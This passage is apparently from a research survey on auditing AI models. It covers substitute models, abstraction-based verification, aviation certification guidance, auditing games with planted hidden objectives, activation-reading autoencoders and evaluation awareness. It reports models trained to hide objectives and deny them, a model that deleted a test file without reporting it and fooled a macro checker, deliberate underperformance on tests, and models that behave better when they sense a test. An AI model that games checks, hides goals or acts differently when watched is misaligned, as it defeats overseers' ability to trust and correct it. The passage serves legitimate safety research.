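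Training does nothing to keep the twin and the deployed model in agreement outside the chosen prompts. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows how a narrow set of examples can select the wrong mechanism. Drori reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then looked for a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Every prompt in the search had one male name and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

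The full model did not rely on the second rule. When both names had the same gender, it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the original prompts. But many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender.

Drori also searched for a circuit that would perform an absurd task, writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. A small circuit with a good score may therefore be something the search assembled rather than something the model uses. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness.

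In these experiments, the circuit misdescribed the sparse model it came from. A safety case built on a narrow twin would have to justify two inferences, from the circuit to the twin and from the twin to the deployed model. Until someone can justify both, the twin is better used as a source of prompts and interventions to try on the deployed model, as it was with the long nested lists.

### Language models built to be readable

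A developer could also follow Rudin's advice and deploy a language model designed to be readable from the start. Guide Labs has built one with 8 billion weights, Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe. Before the output, its computation passes through a layer of "concepts". More than 33,000 of them have names and descriptions, such as a topic or a tone of voice, and about three times as many have none. The model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

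score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token. After the main stages of training, the concept layer accounted for about 88% of the prediction by the company's measure, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts.

The design meets Rudin's standard only for the last step. An auditor can read off exactly how much each named concept contributed to an answer. But the concept layer contains only 4% of the weights, and the rest form an opaque network that determines which concepts are active. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the entire model. A hidden objective could form in the opaque part and affect the answer through unnamed concepts, or through named ones that look innocent.

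The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The first score column shows each model's average on seven benchmarks before instruction training, and the second shows its average on six benchmarks afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
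| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling's base version is within about 10% of its peers on average, although those peers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. After instruction training, which turns a base model into an assistant, Steerling is 26% below the average of the other five models. All of these models are far behind the frontier. The instruction-trained Steerling scores 44.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

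Some of this gap comes from the smaller training budget. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced capability only slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. But the loss was larger when the company tried to remove the residual and force everything through the concepts, so it kept the residual. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same compromise in earlier designs, where a strict layer of concepts hurt performance and developers added an unlabelled pathway to recover it.

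### Serving a distilled student

If a developer serves a distilled student to users, the student is the deployed model, and the auditor can examine it directly. Distillation often removes suppressed skills and backdoors, so a clean student is poor evidence about its teacher. But that same loss may make the student safer to deploy than the teacher.

Developers already deploy student models for general language tasks. There is less evidence that deploying a student is a good way to get rid of a dangerous skill, because the relearning experiments used small networks and some flaws pass to students. A student is still an opaque neural network, so it needs its own full audit.

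### Extracting a program and running it

A developer can sometimes replace a network with a decision tree or a short program that people can read. Most of this work concerns policies, which are models that choose an action in each situation, for example in a game or a factory. A decision tree makes the choice by working through a series of questions about the situation. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes a 2018 method called VIPER, which belongs to a family of methods that work roughly like this:

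1. Run the network and record each situation it meets and the action it chooses.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree gets into.
4. Add these records to the data, fit the tree again and repeat.

The third step matters because one different choice can take the tree into situations the network would never have reached. *ReShap* (2026), by contrast, fits its readable models only to situations the network visits, so they may be less reliable if they are used in place of the network.

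Once the tree is deployed instead of the network, its disagreements with the network no longer undermine the audit, though they can make the tree perform worse. VIPER has a proven bound on the tree's reward. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* extracts logical rules in a setting with finitely many situations, so it can calculate the exact error rate instead of estimating it.

Readable policies have worked on several practical tasks:

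- *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) starts with a network that decides which questions to ask in a repeated survey. It converts the network into one shallow tree per survey round, which researchers can follow by hand. In one example, a mood score below 4 leads to questions about cravings and sleep.
- *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) plans the maintenance of road bridges. It trains a tree directly, without extracting it from a network, and prunes it to a single decision. In 1,000 validation runs, the pruned tree performed comparably to a neural network. An agency can add its own rule, such as rehabilitation whenever more than 10% of an element is in the worst condition.
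- *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns short programs for scheduling jobs. One of its rules gives priority to the job with the most work left when many operations are available and they take similar amounts of time.

A program can be printed and still be hard to understand. Ringer and Tokic (2026) note in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that extracted trees are often too large for people to understand reliably. Their method simplifies a tree one edit at a time, reruns it after each edit, and keeps the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not dropped unacceptably.

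These tasks have a modest number of meaningful inputs and a short list of possible actions, whereas a language model accepts any text and can write almost anything. A tree that reproduced all of its behaviour would be far too large to read. But a readable program could still take over one decision in a system built around a language model, such as whether the model may make a payment without a person's approval. An auditor could read the program's entire payment rule and use it in a control argument, even though the language model requesting the payments remains opaque.

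## When does a proof about one network hold for another?

Distilled students, transcoders and sparse twins usually come with evidence that they match the deployed model on average or on tested inputs. The case for a substitute is much stronger if someone has proved that it stays close to the deployed model on every input in some region. A proof about the substitute in that region then covers the deployed model, with a known allowance for the difference between them.

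### A limit on the gap at every input

Let *f* be the deployed model and *g* the substitute. Each takes an input *x* and returns a number, such as a harm score between 0 and 1. Let *X* be the set of inputs that the claim covers. Suppose that someone has proved two things:

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε for every *x* in *X*

*g*(*x*) ≤ *b* for every *x* in *X*

It follows that

*f*(*x*) ≤ *g*(*x*) + |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *b* + ε for every *x* in *X*

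Here the transfer premise is a theorem, and the claim about *f* can even be an absence claim, since it covers all of *X*.

Suppose a safety case has to show that the harm score stays below 0.5, and a proof shows that *g* never exceeds 0.40. If ε is 0.05, the deployed model's score is at most 0.45, which meets the requirement. If ε is 0.15, the limit is 0.55, which is too high. The deployed model's score may still stay below 0.5 everywhere, but the proof about *g* can't establish that.

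An average gap of 0.05 does not rule out a large gap on a single input. If the two models agree exactly on 11 inputs and differ by 0.6 on a twelfth, the average gap is 0.6/12 = 0.05, and the deployed model's score on the twelfth input could be as high as 1.0. The average supports only a weak claim about how often the deployed model can reach 0.5. Reaching 0.5 requires a gap of at least 0.10, which can occur on at most half of the inputs when the average gap is 0.05. Reconstruction errors for replacement models are also averages, so they have the same weakness.

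Even a bound that holds for every input applies only to the outputs of *f* with its current weights. If an attacker fine-tunes the model, *f* changes and the bound no longer applies.

Finding ε is the hard part, because comparing the models on a sample reveals only the largest gap in that sample, and the gap may be larger between the sampled points. To bound the gap there, an auditor needs to know how fast each model's output can change. Suppose each model's score moves by at most *h* whenever every input number moves by at most *h*. The auditor tests both models on a grid so fine that every point of *X* is within 0.01 of a tested point, and finds no gap above 0.03. Then the gap anywhere in *X* is at most 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.05.

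With five inputs between 0 and 1, this grid has 50⁵ points, or about 310 million, which a computer can check for a small network. With 20 inputs it has about 10³⁴. More importantly, an auditor cannot establish from any number of queries how fast the deployed model's score can change between the tested points. That requires the model's weights, so an auditor who chose a substitute because the deployed weights are secret cannot calculate ε. The method can help an auditor who has the weights but finds the network too large or too complicated to analyse directly.

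### A simpler network that errs on one side

A verification tool takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find an input that violates it. This is very slow for large networks. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but Vidal and Ferry list verifying robustness among the problems that are NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

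To reduce the work, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, proposed verifying a smaller network in place of the original. They build it so that any property proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. A tiny example shows how. Let *x* and *y* be between 0 and 1, and let the original network have two neurons:

*a* = ReLU(2*x* + *y*)

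*b* = ReLU(*x* + 3*y*)

*f* = *a* + 2*b*

Both neurons push the output up. To merge them, take the larger of the two weights on each input and add the two weights on the output:

*m* = ReLU(2*x* + 3*y*)

*g* = 3*m*

Since *m* is never smaller than *a* or *b*, *g* is never smaller than *f*. The largest value of *g* is 15, when *x* and *y* are both 1, so *f* can never exceed 15. This proves that *f* stays below 20 by analysing one neuron instead of two.

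If the requirement is that *f* stays below 12, the smaller network raises an alarm at *x* = *y* = 1, where it gives 15. The original gives 11 there, so the alarm is false. The tool then makes the smaller network more precise and tries again. Verification researchers call the full procedure counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Build a smaller network *g* whose output is never below that of *f*.
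2. Try to prove the property for *g*. If the proof succeeds, the property holds for *f*, and the work is done.
3. If it fails, take the input on which *g* violates the property and run *f* on it. If *f* violates the property too, the tool has found a real fault.
4. If *f* passes, split some of the merged neurons again and go back to step 2.

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example of refinement, in this case splitting one merged neuron again. On the same input, the original network outputs −6, the merged network outputs 6, and the refined network outputs 1. If the requirement were an output below 5, the merged network would raise a false alarm on this input, and the refinement would remove it.

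Real networks need some preparation before merging, because one neuron may push the output up by one route and down by another. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes splitting neurons first, which makes the network bigger without changing its output. Every neuron then has a clear type, and the tool can merge neurons of the same type. When choosing what to restore, the method in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) uses each false alarm to estimate how much accuracy each possible repair would regain, so that the network stays small.

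In the two-neuron example, *g* exceeds *f* by 4 at one corner of the region, and the proof about *g* still holds for *f*. So *g* does not have to be close to *f*, as long as it errs on the safe side. An over-approximation can raise false alarms about the property in question but can never miss a violation of it, whereas a distilled copy can lack a flaw that its teacher has.

The abstract network also doesn't have to be readable, or even usable as a model. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some methods produce an abstract network without the standard structure of a neural network. It also stresses that the original remains the target, so someone must make sure that conclusions about the abstract network apply to the original. The procedure does this in step 1, which uses the original's weights to build *g*, and in step 3, which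 uses the original's outputs to check each alarm.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), which applies the idea to image networks, points out that the tool may keep refining the simplified network until it is back at the original. The method saves time only if it reaches a conclusion before then.

Size is still the main obstacle. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one widely used class of optimisation problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but still call scalability an important challenge. Language models are also difficult because the merging rule above depends on neurons that add up weighted inputs, whereas attention also multiplies activations by one another. A tool would need other ways to bound attention's effect.

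### From the trained model to the one in the aircraft

Aviation regulators already deal with pairs of nearly identical models. Engineers train a network on ordinary computers and then convert it to run on the hardware in an aircraft. In guidance from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the "trained model" from the "inference model", which is the one deployed. The trained model is a very close substitute for the inference model.

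The two can differ for several reasons. Conversion removes whatever only training needs, turns the weights into constants and often changes the file format. Optimisation may change the arithmetic, for example to a number format with fewer digits. Engineers then implement the result in software or on a chip. EASA expects the developer to do the following:

- Set tolerances for how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's.
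- Identify each step of the conversion and optimisation, and confirm that it has no effect on behaviour beyond those tolerances. If an optimisation does have such an effect, it has to go back to the learning stage for verification.
- List the properties that must survive, and verify that they have. EASA expects this to require special techniques, such as formal methods.
- Assess how differences between the training computers and the target hardware, such as different mathematical libraries, could affect the model.
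- Measure the inference model's performance on the test data, explain any divergence from the trained model's results, and check stability and robustness again.
- Test the model on the target hardware and together with the sensors and other parts it will work with.

The developer may omit the assessment of hardware differences if they verify all of the model's properties on the inference model itself, running on the target hardware, because that evidence is already about the deployed model.

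EASA does not object to substitutes as such, and notes in its glossary that the industry often uses surrogate models to represent engines, structures and flight dynamics when physical prototypes are impractical. But it wants fresh evidence after a change as small as a new number format. An auditor has much more reason to want such evidence about a distilled copy, because its weights are entirely different from its teacher's.

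These expectations are not yet binding. EASA (2026) lists a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI from November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the guidance from June 2026. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations where the human user may not be present. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the regulatory proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

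An industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. EUROCAE, the European body writing it jointly with SAE International, lists it on its *WG-114* page as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. In August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, the two bodies' slide presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave the target as June 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not keep learning in service, and it will exclude the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

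### Exact and approximate replication

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) explains that the draft standard's main aim for the step from trained to running model is "semantics preservation". The term can mean that the two models give identical numbers, or only that they give the same classification. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that developers can check a model against. The running model preserves the semantics if it implements the agreed description of the model and still meets every requirement that the trained model met.

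The developer could ensure this by repeating every check on the running model, or by reproducing the training software's calculations exactly, which takes a lot of work and works for only one version of that software. Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, propose an intermediate approach that uses the same kind of reasoning as the uniform bound. For each requirement, the developer sets aside part of the permitted error for implementation.

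Suppose a network estimates distances, and its average error on the test data must be at most 2.0 metres. If the trained model's average error is 1.7 metres, there is a budget of 0.3 metres for differences between the trained model and the running one. As long as the running model's answer is within 0.3 metres of the trained model's on every test input, its average error cannot exceed 2.0 metres. If the trained model's average error were exactly 2.0 metres, there would be no budget, and the safest course would be to replicate the trained model exactly.

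For a classifier, the budget depends on the trained model's margin, which is the gap between its two highest class scores. If each score can shift by up to ε, the top two classes can change places only when the margin is at most 2ε. So if the trained model classifies 98% of test inputs correctly with a margin above 2ε, the running model will classify at least 98% of them correctly.

Exact replication is hard because computers round their results. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Two programs with the same weights can therefore give different answers if they add the same numbers in a different order. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which a developer can specify the model.

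| Level | What the specification fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | Also the number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it |
| SL2 | Also the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials |
| SL3 | Also how the hardware carries out and rounds each operation, so that the outputs are identical |

A more detailed specification leaves less room for the trained and running models to differ, but takes more work to implement. In tests on industrial examples, Valot and colleagues found that running models could meet the same requirements as the trained ones even when they used fewer digits or ran on embedded hardware. Approximate replication can therefore be enough when the trained model meets a requirement by some margin.

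Their limit on the gap covers only the test data, though, not every input the aircraft may meet. That is enough for their purpose because each requirement is also a score on the test data. It would not be enough for an absence claim, since a large gap on one untested input would not affect any of these scores.

Companies that serve language models make similar changes when they reduce the precision of the weights or move a model to different chips. These chips are usually graphics processing units. EASA says existing hardware guidance is insufficient for them, partly because they may not carry out operations in the same order every time. The same model may therefore give slightly different numbers on two runs, and an auditor would need a tolerance that allows for this.

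### Proofs built from explanations

An explanation of how a network works can also be the starting point for a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to try to prove a minimum accuracy for small transformers that had learned to find the largest number in a short list.

The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. A compact proof uses an explanation to cover many lists at once. For example, the explanation might be that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then uses the weights to calculate how much more strongly the network attends to larger numbers, and to bound how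 much everything outside the explanation could interfere. The explanation corresponds to *g*, and the bound to ε.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy. A proof based on a bad explanation is weak but still valid, because the calculation has to allow for whatever the explanation omits. In this respect, compact proofs are safer than attribution graphs, which can look complete while omitting a step.

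The strategies worked on networks from different starting points, but only the method transfers. A researcher who applies a strategy to a second network has to redo the calculation with that network's weights. An auditor could reasonably develop the method on a substitute before applying it to the deployed model.

The main difficulty was that small, unstructured errors added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each able to move a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the effects are independent and random, they will mostly cancel, and their total will typically be about 0.1. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they total 1. A transcoder leaves error terms at every layer of a large model, so a proof based on a transcoder would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

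Later work extended the method to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations had seemed reasonable but gave no useful guarantee. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a short proof about an MLP, which is harder to compress than attention in such networks. Accuracy is easy to define for all of these tasks because every input has a known correct answer.

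### What would a proof about deception prove?

A proof needs a precisely stated property and a region of inputs over which the property should hold. Engineers can supply both for an aircraft component. They can specify the largest acceptable error, and EASA expects them to define the conditions in which the component will operate and to check the model's stability across all of them.

Researchers have no agreed formula for deception. In ordinary language, a model deceives someone if it tries to make them believe something the model takes to be false. To turn this into mathematics, a researcher would have to specify which activations count as the model's beliefs and which calculation counts as trying. Alternatively, a second network could score each answer for deceptiveness. A tool might then prove that the score always stays below 0.5, but a lie that the second network failed to recognise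 would also get a low score. A probe on the deployed model's activations would have the same problem, because the proof would be about the probe's output, and the probe might miss some kinds of deception.

The region is no easier to specify. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and many real prompts are far longer. EASA observed in 2024 that formal methods for checking robustness seemed limited to local evaluations. A local proof about an image can show that small changes in brightness do not alter the answer. Text has no equally useful notion of a small change, since adding "not" can reverse the correct answer, so a proof about prompts close to one example would cover very little of what users might write.

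An auditor could shrink the region to ordinary prompts, but a backdoor's trigger would probably lie outside it. A model that reads web pages and files also receives text that neither the developer nor the user chose.

Developers can avoid both difficulties by proving something narrower about another part of the system, such as a short program that controls a language model's payments. The program might take only the amount, the recipient and a record of approval as inputs, so a tool could prove that it blocks every unapproved payment above a set limit, whatever the language model writes.

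## What does inspecting the deployed network itself reveal and miss?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model is free of deception, so an auditor with the deployed weights has to search them for signs of it using imperfect tools. Researchers test how well such searches work by running auditing games, in which people try to find a flaw deliberately built into a model (a "model organism") without being told what the flaw is.

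### A planted objective

Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. Their model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that pursued high scores from reward models, the networks that grade answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reused the model and describe how Marks and colleagues planted the flaw:

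1. The model trained on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

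Four teams looked for the hidden objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. Training data seems to have mattered more than any method of inspecting the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes with this model relied crucially on access to that data. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the audit in 2025 with AI agents instead of human teams, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped largely by letting the agents search for incriminating text.

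Marks and colleagues wrote an explanation of the flaw into the training data, where an auditor could find it. A real hidden objective might develop without any document that describes it, so the game is limited evidence about real audits.

### Which tools find planted behaviours?

One planted flaw cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench. Its main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. To implant each behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models to deny the behaviour, either by imitating evasive answers or with KTO, a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

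An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. In every run, it could also chat with the model it was investigating, and it submitted ten guesses at the end. A run succeeded if any guess matched the implanted behaviour. The table gives the overall success rates for some of the tools.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
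|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The tool fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a vector to the activations that should make answers more honest | 22.3% |

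The figures for text completion, user sampling and prefilling come from versions in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat alone. All three require access to the audited model itself, with more control over it than a chat window gives, but they don't require its weights or activations.

White-box tools helped with some models but not others. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations, the figures were 34.4% and 33.5%. After KTO training, white-box tools did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had KTO training,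 the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model argued against regulating AI, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the autoencoder showed features for AI governance and the agent then asked about policy. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped to expose this. User sampling helped because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there.

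Some failures occurred because the agent did not follow up on what the tool showed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as agents improve, so their ranking of tools may change. Black-box tools also fell short in another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, where auditors with only black-box access could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

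### From activations to text and back

Much of the difficulty with white-box tools is that somebody has to interpret their output. A natural language autoencoder produces English instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. Run the model on a text and record its activations *h* at one layer and one token.
2. Insert *h* into the first copy, the verbalizer, in the place where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
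3. Give only this description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which stops at the layer that *h* came from. It produces an estimate, *ĥ*.
4. Train the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation and E means the average over many texts. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing *h̄*, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstructor's squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing *h̄*.

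This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early experiments, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

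The method's most useful result so far came from Claude Opus 4.6. Early checkpoints of this model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user's first language was really Russian. This claim appeared well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The same pattern appeared in four other transcripts with four other languages.

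They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were right about something important, because they led to a prediction that anyone with access to the data could check. An auditor who had examined another company's model would have had no reason to look for this fault.

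The method also did well in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues devised. Agents that were limited to chatting with the model and reading descriptions of its activations could identify the hidden objective without seeing any training data. The autoencoder had not been trained on the invented Oxford documents, although its two networks started as copies of a model that had been trained on them. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

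But the result depended on the choice of layer. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network. The output of one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through included individual habits of the model but not their common cause. The researchers used that same depth when they evaluated the method on Opus 4.6. The right layer may differ between models, and an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is cannot know which layer would reveal it.

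The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one description included the name of a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm those themes by other means.

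More training does not necessarily fix this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. A different training objective kept the gains and slowed the growth of these errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but some fell as it continued. A high reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder will be in an audit.

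### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report on its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards now include searches for internal signs that the model recognises when it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed internal signs that the model recognized a test. The experiments used long audits and honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for artificial or test-like situations became active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. Suppressing these features made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more, but it was still at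 least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a natural language autoencoder to look for signs of test recognition in 16 sets of test transcripts. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. The rate was above 5% for 10 of the 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50 transcripts), and both transcripts were conversations about designing tests.

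The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the fullest figures. Anthropic had an automated auditor test the model in simulated scenarios, then removed the scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. A verbalizer described the activations at the start of each of the model's turns.

| Signs of test recognition | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None, in activations or text | 83.0% |
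| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Present, in most cases only in the activations | 7.6% |

In one scenario, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation. The descriptions labeled the conversation a safety evaluation, though the model's text never did. For comparison, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions and found signs of test recognition in seven, or roughly 0.3%.

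To find out whether this affects behaviour, the researchers recorded activations from an earlier version of the model on matched pairs of prompts, such as one in which an AI agent recognises a test and one in which it does not. They subtracted one set from the other to get a vector, then suppressed that vector while the model ran. They tried three vectors related to testing and several random ones. Suppressing each of the three testing vectors reduced how often the model mentioned tests, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Scores for deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

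These experiments show that ordinary test scores can be somewhat too favourable, but not by how much. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two interpretations that Anthropic gave of similar results for that model. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than in tests. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also consider this with real users, and suppressing that consideration would remove a useful safeguard. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to test which interpretation is right.

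The Mythos Preview card also describes signs that the model was considering how it would be graded. When a task forbade macros, the model used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer described this as a trick to get past a checker. In another task, the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify and did not report it. The verbalizer's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning influenced the model's actions.

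The tools also did not all agree. The sparse autoencoder had no feature for graders in the deletion case, which Anthropic attributes to limits of the autoencoder. A separate probe for test recognition agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The uranium scenario is more convincing than most because both methods flagged it.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its activations indicate it recognises these actions as transgressive. A record of its outputs would show the actions but might not show this recognition.

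### Are reading tools also substitutes?

The verbalizer is a separate network that gives a simplified account of the original, so one could argue that an auditor who uses it is still relying on a substitute. In a strong version of this argument, Šekrst and Geld say that a description passes the reconstruction test if it contains enough information to identify an activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does.

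Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual statements from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Deleting true statements worsened it most on average, but deleting false statements on a related topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. A false statement can therefore improve the reconstruction. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

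Šekrst and Geld also question the evidence about test recognition. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned tests less often or equally often. When they strengthened and weakened internal signs of test recognition, the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial would have changed in the same way. Their objection seems right. The experiments show that the activations carry information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the model believes it is being tested. The weaker conclusion is enough for many audits, because a model could use that information to behave differently whether or not it counts as a belief.

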